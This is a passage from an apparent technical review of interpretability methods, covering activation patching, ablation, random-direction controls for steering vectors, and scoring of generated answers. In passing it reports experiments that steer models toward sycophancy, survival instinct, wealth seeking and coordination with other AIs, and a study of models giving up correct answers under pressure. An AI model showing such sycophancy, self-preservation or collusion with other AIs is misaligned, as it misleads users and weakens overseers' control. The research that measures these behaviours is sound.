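divergence for both ≈ ½ Var(u) + ½ Var(v) + Cov(u, v)

The ratio is then 2 for two identical changes, 1 for unrelated ones and 0 for equal and opposite ones. All the reported ratios are in this range, so they could arise without any interaction between the heads. For one "redundant" pair, the separate divergences summed to 0.019 and the joint divergence was 0.004. Removing the stronger head alone must have produced at least half the sum, 0.0095, so removing both heads changed the output less than removing that one. This suggests that the two heads push the output in opposite directions.

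Recovery and removal differed most for interventions on directions in the residual stream at layer 18. Adding a persona's eight main directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the shift for the approval-seeking persona, 86% for the harmony-seeking one and 40% for the conflict-avoidant one. Only the 98% figure is fairly stable, since the standard deviations for the other two were above 200 points. Removing 32 such directions from a persona's own run had an effect of less than 0.3%, on a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 100% is the effect of zeroing the layer.

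Jain and colleagues attribute the gap to redundant representations. Part of the gap comes from the scales, because they measure recovery against the persona's own effect but removal against the effect of destroying a layer. Their probe results also fit poorly with redundancy. After they removed ten directions at layer 18, the probe identified the three personas correctly 34% of the time on average, which is chance level, so little information about the persona was left at that layer for a linear probe to find. Later layers may instead have retrieved this information by attending to the system prompt again, since the removal affected only the last token.

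### Bringing a concept into reportable form

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) studies how a model puts a concept it has inferred into a form it can report. Most of the experiments use Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt has a table that assigns symbols to four languages, followed by a passage in one of them. The question asks for either the language or its symbol, and a control question asks only whether the passage contains a question mark.

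Mazaheri detects the concept inside the network with a Jacobian lens, an averaged linear map that estimates how the residual stream at one layer affects the stream at the end. The model's final matrix then ranks all tokens, and the readout is the rank of the language's name. This rank measures how strongly an internal state would promote the name relative to other tokens. It does not measure the probability of an answer or the text the model generates.

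Mazaheri replaced activations at the last tokens of the prompt with activations from a donor prompt whose passage was in another language. At layer 39, patching the attention output raised the donor language's rank 85% as far, on a logarithmic scale, as patching the whole residual stream. Patching the MLP in that layer lowered the rank, and no MLP tested between layers 36 and 42 contributed positively. Mazaheri concludes that attention gathers the concept into these last tokens midway through the network.

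The evidence for a particular depth depends on using a logarithmic scale. On that scale, patching the stream at layer 39 had 25 to 38 times the effect of any patch below the window. By percentile rank, it had only 1.1 to 2.7 times the effect, and the intervals included a ratio of 1. The vocabulary has 248,320 tokens, so a token that moves from 25th place to first changes its percentile by only 0.0001.

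The results also depend on the choice of donors. On a second task, which involves tracking objects as they change places, Mazaheri assigned donors at random four times. Each time, between 15 and 23 of the 42 components had a significant effect, but only 14 did in all four. Most of the unstable results were for single heads, so a head found with one set of donors may not be found with another.

Mazaheri measures behaviour by checking whether the patched model picks the symbol that its own table gives for the donor's language. On 80 pairs of prompts, three patches at layer 39 raised the lens readout for the donor's language by similar amounts, 1.63 to 1.83 on the logarithmic scale. Patching the whole stream produced the predicted symbol in 29 pairs, patching the attention output in one, and patching its most important head in none. The two smaller patches still raised the predicted symbol's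 margin over the other wrong symbols by 0.35 to 0.44, compared with 2.56 for the stream patch. Components can therefore have nearly equal effects on a readout of the concept but very different effects on the answer.

Patching more components still had a much smaller effect than patching the residual stream. Mazaheri replaced all fourteen attention and MLP outputs from layers 36 to 42 with the donor's. This raised the rate of the predicted symbol, relative to the average for the other wrong symbols, by 2.5 points (95% interval −1.7 to 8.3). Replacing the residual stream after layer 42 raised it by 42.5 points (28.3 to 56.7).

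The stream after layer 42 is the stream entering layer 36 plus those fourteen outputs. Replacing only the outputs keeps everything that earlier layers wrote, including anything about the original language. Yet replacing the stream at or before layer 33 had no effect on the answers either. Changing the answers may require replacing both parts, as in the third row of the invented example. Layers after an early patch may also read the original passage again and undo the patch. Mazaheri adds that fourteen substituted outputs may be inconsistent with one another in a non-linear network.

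The patching test measured recovery because it copied in a donor's outputs. In the removal test, Mazaheri replaced activations with their average over other prompts of the same kind.

| Question | Change in accuracy after averaging the stream at layer 39 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | −60 points | −74 to −46 |
| Give its symbol | −12 points | −22 to −4 |
| Control | +8 points | +2 to +16 |

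Mean-ablating the most important attention head at layer 39 lowered accuracy on the symbol question by 6 points, or three answers out of 50, and the interval for this drop reached zero. Mazaheri describes the gathering by attention as necessary but not sufficient. The patching results support "not sufficient", but the evidence for "necessary" is weaker because only removing the whole stream had a clear selective effect.

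All these accuracies come from a forced choice among the listed answers. Mazaheri reports that on one set of trials the unpatched model was right 95.5% of the time by forced choice, but the correct answer was the top token in the full vocabulary only 14.4% of the time, often because a line break ranked first. The 29 changed answers are therefore changes in how the model ranked the four answer symbols. The experiment did not generate any later tokens, so it is unknown whether the model would write the new symbol after the line break.

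## Steering directions compared with random directions

Jain and colleagues scored the removal of persona directions so that zero meant the same effect as removing random directions. Such a baseline serves the same purpose as random heads in head ablations, but a change along a random direction can be any size, so the researcher also has to choose the size.

### Adding a direction and projecting one out

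Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

Steering adds αv to an activation x, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. Contrastive activation addition is a common way to find v. It takes pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers, such as agreeing and disagreeing with the user, and averages the differences between their activations.

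Projecting a direction out removes whatever the activation has along it. If v has length 1, then x · v is the activation's position along v, and

x′ = x − (x · v)v

Projecting out a unit vector v sets the component of each activation x along v to zero, so it is zero ablation of a single direction. Steering moves every activation by the same distance, while projection moves each one by |x · v|, which depends on the prompt and can be close to zero.

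### Building the floor

The random-direction floor is the effect of the same intervention along random directions of matched size. For steering, a researcher can measure it in five steps:

1. Draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where d is the number of entries in the activation.
2. Divide the resulting vector by its length. Every direction is now equally likely, because the probability density of such a vector depends only on its length.
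3. Multiply it by the length of αv, so that the random push is exactly as large as the learned one.
4. Add it at the same layer and token positions, on the same prompts, and calculate the same readout.
5. Repeat with new draws, and see where the learned direction's effect falls in the distribution of random effects.

A random direction usually overlaps very little with a learned one. The squares of a random unit vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. This holds for any choice of perpendicular axes, including one whose first axis is the learned direction, so the typical overlap between the two directions is 1/√d. Many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have d = 4096, which gives 1/64. A random push typically moves the activation only about 1.6% as far along the learned direction as a steering push of the same size.

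The average effect of random directions can understate how much they change the score. A direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, and if the readout changes roughly in proportion to the size of the steering vector, their effects cancel. The average is then close to zero even if every direction changes the score a lot. The spread of the random effects is a better baseline, unless the readout can't be negative, as with KL divergence.

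### Why removal is harder to match

A random direction can be a poor control for projection because removing it barely changes the activation. If r is a random unit vector, (x · r)² averages |x|²/d, so projecting r out removes on average 1/d of the activation's squared length. At d = 4096, the removed piece is typically about 1.6% as long as the activation, and removing it shortens the activation by only about 0.01%. The component along a learned direction may be much larger. If it is a fifth as long as the activation, removing it is a change nearly 13 times as large as a typical random removal, and that alone could explain a larger effect.

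The researcher could instead subtract a vector along a random direction r, with the same length as the component that ablating the learned direction removes. This matches the size of the change, but it shifts the activation along r instead of removing its existing component along r, so it is no longer an ablation.

Researchers can also draw the random vectors from a Gaussian with the same covariance as real activations, which favours directions along which activations vary. Suppose activations vary equally along 100 of the 4,096 dimensions and not at all along the rest. A covariance-matched direction then accounts for an average of 1/100 of an activation's squared deviation from the mean, compared with 1/4096 for an isotropic direction, which is drawn without regard to the activations. Ablating the covariance-matched direction therefore typically removes a component 10% as long as the deviation,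 rather than 1.6%.

The choice of random direction also matters when adding directions to activations. In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan perturbed early activations of GPT-2 small in various directions and measured the KL divergence of the output. Isotropic directions had much less effect than covariance-matched ones, so a steering direction can easily exceed an isotropic baseline. Perturbations toward another real activation seemed to have even more effect, but Stefan later added a note that baseline effects discovered in follow-up work might largely explain this difference.

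When researchers remove several features at once, they can use controls that match the number of features or the length of the removed vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both controls with sparse autoencoder features in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They subtracted the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after written reasoning, then measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Removing the same number of other features had almost no effect, and neither did removing a set chosen to match the length of the vector subtracted for the shared features. The length-matched control is more important because removing the shared features lowered the probability nearly as much as removing the same number of the most active features, which suggests that the shared features are large. The experiment measured probability,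 so it doesn't show how many answers changed.

### Three controls and twenty draws

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) provides the most thorough random-direction baseline for steering. Raj tested contrastive activation addition on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each test question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't, and the score was the option-restricted probability of the answer that showed it.

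For each model and behaviour, Raj used one set of questions to choose a layer and a strength, while limiting the loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions. Across 109 distinct settings, steering moved the score in the intended direction by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144).

Raj compared each setting with 20 directions from each of three kinds of control:

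- *Same length*: isotropic Gaussian directions, as in the five steps above.
- *Shuffled labels*: directions calculated from the same pairs of examples, but with the two members of each pair swapped at random.
- *Same disruption*: random directions at whatever strength changes the next-token distribution on 48 unrelated prompts as much as steering does, to within 10% in KL divergence.

The last control is stricter than matching length if a random push disturbs the output less than a learned push of the same length. The table pools the results for the four models.

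| Control | Mean gain of the control | Settings where steering exceeds the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Same disruption | 0.003 | 84% |

Signed effects would cancel in any case, so the near-zero means are not decisive. The last column is more informative. Shuffled labels give the highest threshold there, and steering in Llama 3.1 exceeded it in only 17 of 32 settings.

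The construction of the shuffled directions may explain this. Swapping the members of a pair reverses the sign of its difference, so a shuffled direction is still a combination of the differences that produced the learned one. Its typical overlap with the learned direction is at least

(length of the average difference) / (typical length of a single difference)

however many pairs there are. If this ratio is a quarter, the shuffled vector, once rescaled, typically pushes the activation along the learned direction a quarter as far as steering does, forward or backward at random. That is 16 times the overlap of an isotropic draw at d = 4096. The control is demanding partly because it contains some of what it is supposed to exclude.

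Twenty draws also limit what any single comparison can show. If the learned direction were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. The one-sided permutation p-value is

p = (1 + number of random effects at least as large) / (number of draws + 1)

and with 20 draws it can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048. That barely passes the conventional threshold for one test. Correcting for 109 tests by dividing the threshold by 109 would require at least 2,179 draws per setting.

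Software usually places the 97.5th percentile of 20 values about halfway between the largest and the second largest. A random direction would exceed it between 5% and 10% of the time, so Raj treats the reported percentages as descriptive. Even 72% is far above that rate, so the overall result is sound, although many of the 109 settings reuse the same direction at different strengths and are not independent.

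### The letter or its meaning

If a steering direction has a larger effect than random directions of the same size, this shows that the direction matters and not only the size of the change. It doesn't show what the direction controls. For example, in a multiple-choice test where C is the right answer, a direction that only makes the model prefer the letter C will outperform almost any random direction.

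Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether the effect of steering follows the answer letters or the labels they stand for. Their main dataset, NormBank, describes behaviour in a setting and labels it taboo, normal or expected. They derived steering directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters while keeping the directions fixed. They measured the shift towards the original letter and the shift towards whichever letter now stood for the original label. Each shift is the change in the difference in log-probability between the target and its opposite, after subtracting the average effect of five random directions of the same length.

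| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The two explanations predict the same result with the original letters, where a researcher would report a shift of 4.63 above the random floor. When the letters are reassigned, most of the shift stays with the letter, and in two of the five cases steering moves the model slightly away from the intended label.

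Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the steering direction responsible for its effect on the letters. They calculated how small changes in the activation affect the logit differences between the letters, and kept the 2 to 16 dimensions that affect them most. The part of the steering direction in these dimensions had 15.4% of its squared length and 96.3% of its effect on the letters. The rest of the direction retained only 1.0% of the effect. A direction taken from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, had almost no effect on the letters.

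The pattern did not hold on a dataset of everyday social judgements, where steering followed the labels under all five reassignments. But that experiment used middle layers, whereas the main one intervened three quarters of the way through each network. When Gao and colleagues varied the depth on NormBank, the labels had the advantage at the halfway point and the letters had it later, so the exception may come from the depth and not the dataset. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the labels in a test that also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or numbers, but it followed the letters in the depth test, which used A, B and C and scored option-restricted probability.

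The results from Raj are less vulnerable to this problem. Raj scores each answer by its meaning, whichever letter it has, so a preference for one letter would cancel out if the letters were balanced. In three of the four models, the chosen layers were also near the middle or earlier.

### From option scores to written answers

For three behaviours, Raj also had each steered model answer 24 open-ended prompts with greedy decoding. A language model judge rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

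| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. It could reduce refusal but not increase it, and it increased hallucination even when it was meant to reduce it. The hallucination directions had worked on TruthfulQA, a different set of questions, when the models chose between two answers. In seven of eight tests there, steering moved the score the intended way, with an interval that excluded zero. Since the directions still worked on new questions, the failure to reduce hallucination more likely came from the change from choosing an answer to writing one.

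General disruption would produce an equal rise in both directions, and a random direction of matched size would have been a good test of whether disruption caused the rise. But the random controls covered only the option scores, so the written answers have no random baseline. Raj also did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings.

Free writing revealed failures that a choice between two options can't show. In 12 of 288 sets of replies, at least one reply was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit, and Raj excluded those sets before the judging. Accuracy on written school mathematics fell by an average of 10.2 points at settings chosen to lower multiple-choice benchmark scores by at most 3 points. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

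Gao and colleagues found similar disagreements between multiple-choice scores and written answers when they tested published steering directions on two Llama 2 chat models. Steering toward refusal greatly raised the original multiple-choice score but did not increase written refusals (−0.13, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). For sycophancy, the multiple-choice score fell by 0.48 while the written answers became 1.11 points more sycophantic. Hallucination increased on both measures. The three judge models agreed closely with human ratings on 180 replies, so judging errors probably don't explain the disagreements. However, the multiple-choice and open-ended tests used different steering strengths, which may partly explain them.

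In both studies, steering increased sycophancy in written replies but did not increase refusals. Their results for hallucination differed. As with first-token mismatch, the option score can change without a corresponding change in the reply.

Im and Li (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about multiple-choice scores in an earlier paper, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They compared four ways of calculating a steering direction in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The mean difference between paired activations came first on all seven multiple-choice datasets. When GPT-4 rated answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, this method came first on four datasets and second on the other three, behind a direction taken from a trained classifier. Im and Li concluded that their findings generalised to open-ended generation.

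The methods ranked in largely the same order, but the sizes of their effects changed. The table shows the difference in rating between steering toward and away from each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| Choosing one box in Newcomb's problem | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Wealth seeking | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| Survival instinct | 0.89 | 1.46 |
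| Self-awareness | 0.76 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Average | 1.09 | 1.65 |

The mean difference has the most wins for written answers, but the classifier has a larger average effect, mostly because of corrigibility. Steering toward refusal with the mean difference gave the right option a probability of 88%, the highest of the seven, but the corresponding difference in written answers was only 0.4 points.

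Im and Li calculated new directions from written responses for the open-ended test, so their two tests don't compare one intervention under two readouts. A method could do well on both with two different directions. Their result is somewhat encouraging for a researcher choosing a method, but it doesn't show that a direction that works on the options will work in the text.

### When a random direction changes the story

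Random directions can visibly affect text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct to write long stories and steered it toward or away from "social" events, which change the relations between characters. They took the direction from a classifier that predicted from the model's activations whether the next event would be social. Another language model divided each story into events and labelled them, and the readout was the average share of social events per story.

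As a control, Jung and colleagues used one random direction of the same length, perpendicular to the learned one. The table gives the differences in percentage points at the two highest strengths, with 100 stories per condition. The strengths are multiples of the usual spread of activations along the learned direction.

| Comparison | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, against no steering | −6.58 | −7.81 |
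| Toward social events, against no steering | +17.13 | +26.07 |
| Away from social events, against no steering | −24.36 | −32.70 |
| Toward social events, against the random direction | +23.70 | +33.88 |
| Away from social events, against the random direction | −17.78 | −24.88 |

The learned direction had a larger effect than the random one at both strengths. Steering seems better at removing social events than at adding them when compared with unsteered stories, but better at adding them when compared with the random direction. The random baseline is fairer if any push of this size reduces social events by about 7 points, but not if the reduction is specific to the one random direction used, in which case pushing the opposite way along it would have raised the share of social events.

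The 95% intervals for the random effect exclude zero at both strengths, but they describe variation between stories, not between directions. More stories would make the estimate for this one direction more precise but wouldn't show what effect other random directions would have. With only one random direction, a permutation test over directions can't give a p-value below 1/2. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control.

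Their pilot experiment with Gemma-4-31B shows that directions of equal length can damage text to different degrees. At strength 8, steering toward social events lowered their share by 11.7 points, and steering away lowered it by 13.9. The annotator judged that 22 of 30 stories had degenerated when steered toward social events, and 29 of 30 when steered away. At higher strengths, no steered story contained a recognisable event, so the social share was counted as zero. The random direction caused no such breakdown at any strength. A researcher who looked only at steering away would have seen social events fall well beyond the random floor, and might have mistaken the breakdown of the text for successful steering.

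### A search for a capitulation direction

The data used to find a direction can make it appear to work before anyone steers with it. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that marks when a model is about to give up a correct answer under pressure. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered general-knowledge questions, received one of four objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim of expertise, and answered again.

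To measure the outcome, a judge model decided whether each written reply settled on a different, wrong answer (a flip), dropped the correct answer without choosing another, or kept it. Qwen flipped 41.8% of its correct answers and Llama flipped 43.1%. Including dropped answers would have raised these rates to 43.2% and 51.4%, widening the gap because Llama dropped answers much more often. Searching the replies for the correct answer underestimated capitulation by 18 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars".

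Aamir and Bin Adil then took the activations at the last token before the second answer and calculated the mean difference between flips and kept answers to the same question. Used as a direction, this difference separated the two groups with a ROC-AUC of 0.81 in a pilot with 52 replies from Qwen. Each activation had 1,536 entries, about 30 times the number of replies. With so few examples, the direction can fit chance features of the replies, because each reply is classified using an average it helped to determine.

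Their validation protocol has four parts:

- *Held-out questions*: they calculate the direction without a given question and test it on that question. Holding out single replies would not be enough, because replies to the same question share most of their prompt.
- *Shuffled labels*: they repeat the whole procedure 20 times with flips and kept answers randomly relabelled within each question.
- *Positive control*: they use the same procedure to find a direction that should exist, namely whether the prompt contains an objection at all.
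- *A threshold set in advance*: the held-out ROC-AUC must reach 0.70 and exceed the shuffled average by two standard deviations.

On held-out questions, the pilot score of 0.81 fell to 0.53. With the full data, the best layer scored 0.582 in Qwen, against a threshold of 0.574 from the shuffled runs, and 0.548 in Llama, against a threshold of 0.581. Qwen's small margin means little because its score is the highest of 28 layers. The shuffled runs averaged 0.504, which suggests that the best layer was not selected for each random labeling in the same way. The positive control scored 1.000 in both models.

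That perfect score shows that the procedure works, but not that it can detect a faint signal, because an objection changes the prompt's length and wording as well as its meaning. Aamir and Bin Adil argue that a ROC-AUC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have been well above the shuffled thresholds. Their result therefore counts against a strong linear signal at this position in two small models. It does not rule out signals at other positions, in larger models, or spread over several directions.

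They planned to test the direction causally only if it passed the threshold, so they did not steer with it or remove it. Whether a direction must predict a behavior before it is tested by steering is debatable. In Gemma-4-31B, a direction that Jung and colleagues studied predicted social events well but could not control them. Conversely, a direction that fails to predict capitulation might still cause it, because an intervention can work through a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described, along which activations hardly vary in normal use.

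## Answers of many tokens in retrieval, arithmetic and rhyme

An answer of fifty tokens, unlike a one-token answer, has no obvious place to score the model. The researcher can measure how probable a finished text is under the model, or let the model write an answer and evaluate that. An intervention can barely change the probability of the finished text yet ruin the generated answer, or sharply lower that probability yet leave the generated answer almost intact.

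### Scoring a fixed text

The first method is teacher forcing, which the chart-reading study used for answers of several tokens. It takes only one run of the model over the prompt and the fixed answer, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ,

log P(answer | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

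Some studies instead count the share of positions at which the fixed token is the model's top token.

If the fixed answer's token ranks first at every position, greedy decoding writes that answer. If another token ranks higher at any position, teacher forcing and free generation can give different results. Suppose the fixed answer is "12 + 5 = 17, 17 × 2 = 34", which has 11 tokens, and an ablation lowers the probability of the first "17" from 0.9 to 0.3 while "16" rises to 0.6. Under teacher forcing, the model still receives the correct 17, so the remaining tokens can stay as probable as before. If they do, the average log-probability falls by only 0.10 per token, and the top-ranked token still matches the fixed answer at ten of the eleven positions. In free generation, the model writes 16 and probably goes on to 32.

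Teacher forcing can also exaggerate an ablation's effect. If the ablation makes the model begin with "Adding five gives 17", the fixed text becomes improbable even though the model reaches the same answer.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such choices matter for edited facts. The study corrected Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions it had answered wrongly, one edit at a time. An edit changes the weights, so it applies at every token. The table shows success rates when the prompt includes a task instruction. Each column keeps the changes made in the columns before it, and in the first three the reply is cut at the length of the reference answer.

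| Editing method | Teacher forcing, share of tokens matched | Free generation, share of tokens matched | Verdict of a judge model | Verdict when the model decides where to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.937 | 0.800 | 0.751 | 0.528 |
| ROME | 0.930 | 0.851 | 0.783 | 0.556 |
| MEMIT | 0.907 | 0.786 | 0.704 | 0.529 |
| WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory | 0.838 | 0.592 | 0.482 | 0.108 |

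ROME ranks first in every column except teacher forcing, where fine-tuning does. Every method's largest drop comes from letting the model end its own answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of that drop therefore comes from the added text rather than from failure to produce the new fact.

For open-ended tasks, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) samples a reply from the intact model and looks for the components needed to recover exactly that reply. The reference text is therefore something the model would write, but a component can still appear necessary if removing it only changes the wording.

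### One patch or a change at every token

How long the intervention lasts also matters in free generation. A single patch changes one position and may influence later tokens, but the model computes new activations for every token it writes, and these can outweigh the patch's effect. Ablation and steering usually stay in place throughout generation.

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) tested how often patching one activation makes a correct reply false or a false reply correct. Akarlar sampled 20 completions of each prompt from Qwen2.5-1.5B and kept the prompts that produced both correct and false completions. Each patch replaced one layer's activation at the first generated token with the activation from another completion of the same prompt. The model then generated the rest freely. At the most effective layer, patching from a false completion made 87.5% of correct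 completions false. Patching from a correct completion corrected at most 33.3% of false ones.

Akarlar concludes that it is easier to move a model into a false answer than out of one. Base rates may explain much of the difference. Without any patch, resampling these prompts gave a correct completion only 10.4% of the time, so a patch that merely disrupted a correct completion could often make it false. The control patches don't settle this, because they were used only to test whether false completions became correct.

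Later tokens can also restore an answer while the intervention is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models toward an unrelated topic at every generated token. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing body positions, and a judge model scored this attempt 0 out of 100. After writing that it had made a mistake, Llama started again, and its second attempt scored 75.

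Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of its replies, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. The off-topic text seems to trigger many of the restarts, since an unsteered model given an off-topic opening restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time. A score based on the first few tokens would miss all of these recoveries.

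### Fifty heads that retrieve an answer

Scores for individual tokens can still predict what happens to generated text. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for attention heads that find an answer in a long passage. They used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long text and asks a question that shares few words with the needle. To name the right person, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" in the needle but raise the logit of "Yuki". Earlier methods select heads that attend to the token the model writes, so they can miss such a head.

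Logit-Contribution Scoring applies direct logit attribution separately to each position that a head reads from. The contribution of a position is the head's attention weight on it, multiplied by how much the information copied from there raises the answer token's logit. Then

score = (sum over the needle) − (length of needle / length of remaining text) × (sum over the remaining text)

In an example from Gema and colleagues, the 12 tokens of the needle contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaled down to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. They average this score over the steps at which the model wrote a correct answer token.

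They then ablated the highest-scoring heads at every token, including those the model generated. They call this mean ablation, but the mean replaces each head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, rather than its output. The head still copies information from the passage, but its query no longer depends on the text. (They describe the software as setting the queries to zero, which would spread attention evenly over all positions.) Replacing the queries is a milder intervention than zeroing the heads' outputs.

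The readout was ROUGE-L, the length of the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order, divided by the length of the reference. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B on 800 new trials with greedy decoding.

| How the 50 ablated heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Attended token matches written token, on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Attended token matches written token, on literal retrieval | 0.292 |
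| Same formula as the new score, with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of how many were removed. Gema and colleagues call 0.292 the strongest baseline result, but the attention-only version of their own formula came closer to the full version's result, at 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did more damage than the full one, as removing 20 heads reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118 with the former and 0.369 with the latter.

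A ROUGE-L of zero doesn't distinguish between naming the wrong person, refusing and writing nonsense. The ablation is unlikely to have broken the model generally, because it left simple arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts close to normal. It also worsened literal retrieval in five of the six models tested, though less than it worsened performance on NoLiMa, so the heads are not specific to non-literal questions.

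The result partly follows from the method, since removing heads chosen for raising the answer's logit should lower that logit. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores and found little effect. They argue that these heads also contribute strongly to the answer, but by reading text outside the needle. However, a head can also get a negative score by reading the needle and lowering the answer's logit, and removing such a head should not hurt performance. Better evidence comes from MuSiQue, a benchmark they had not used to choose the heads, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs. Ablating the 50 heads that most raise the answer's logit reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on it from 0.55 to 0.08, while ablating random heads changed it by at most 0.05.

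The score and the text are more likely to agree in this experiment because the score comes from tokens that the model itself wrote, the answers are only two to five tokens long, and removing 50 heads together leaves fewer backups. The evidence for any single head is much weaker. When Gema and colleagues patched heads one at a time in Qwen3-8B and scored the logit difference, only two of the ten strongest heads were among the ten with the highest Logit-Contribution scores.

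### A patch that starts a calculation

In worked arithmetic, the model can do most of the calculation after the intervention. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran GSM8K problems with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for only the final number. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% with the first prompt and 8.7% with the second. They patched the residual stream from one token of the worked solution into the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer. They applied the patch once, and the model then wrote up to 400 tokens with greedy decoding.

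They scored the patches in two ways. A patch succeeds if the last number in the reply is the correct answer. The patch effect uses p, the original probability of the token with which the unpatched model answered, and p′, its probability after the patch:

patch effect = (p − p′) / p′

If this probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the patch effect is 17. The patch effect measures how far the model has moved away from its old answer, but not whether it has moved toward the correct one. The old answer was wrong on 91% of the problems. A patch can produce a large patch effect by causing an empty reply or by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

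Both scores are higher in the middle and late layers than in the early ones, but they rank some types of token differently. Although patches from punctuation shifted the old answer more than patches from number tokens did, only 16.1% of the punctuation patches succeeded, compared with 32.3% of the number patches. The number tokens in this category are often the final answer itself, and patching one in mostly replaces one number with another. Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest that this is why the shift is smaller.

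The next table shows what Llama wrote after patches from the first and last quarters of the worked solution.

| Type of reply | Share, first quarter | Share, last quarter | Success rate, all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% |
| Abbreviated reasoning | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% |
| No answer, noise or empty | 17.1% | 20.5% | 0% to 3.0% |

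Overall, 33.6% of patches from the first quarter succeeded, compared with 22.0% from the last. Most of that gap comes from a difference in the mix of reply types. If patches from the last quarter had produced the same mix as those from the first, but kept their own success rate for each type, about 30% would have succeeded.

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single activations contain enough information to solve the problem. But the patch may have supplied only the start of an explanation, and the model may have worked out the solution in the later tokens. A patch from the word "find", for example, led the model to begin with "find the number of pears" and then work through the problem. The question is still in the prompt, and Llama usually solves such problems when it reasons in writing.

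The random control fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer. The content of the activation therefore matters in most cases, but that content could be a cue to start reasoning. Replies that give only a number are a stricter test because they contain no written calculation. They were correct 10.8% of the time, little more than without a patch. For patches from the last quarter, the rate was 15.3%, so late tokens may carry some information about the answer itself.

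The reply's length limit also changes which patches seem most useful. With fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter could solve the most problems, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token position and layer. With the two longest limits, the best single combination in the first quarter solved 71% and 80% of the problems, while the best in any other quarter solved at most 24%.

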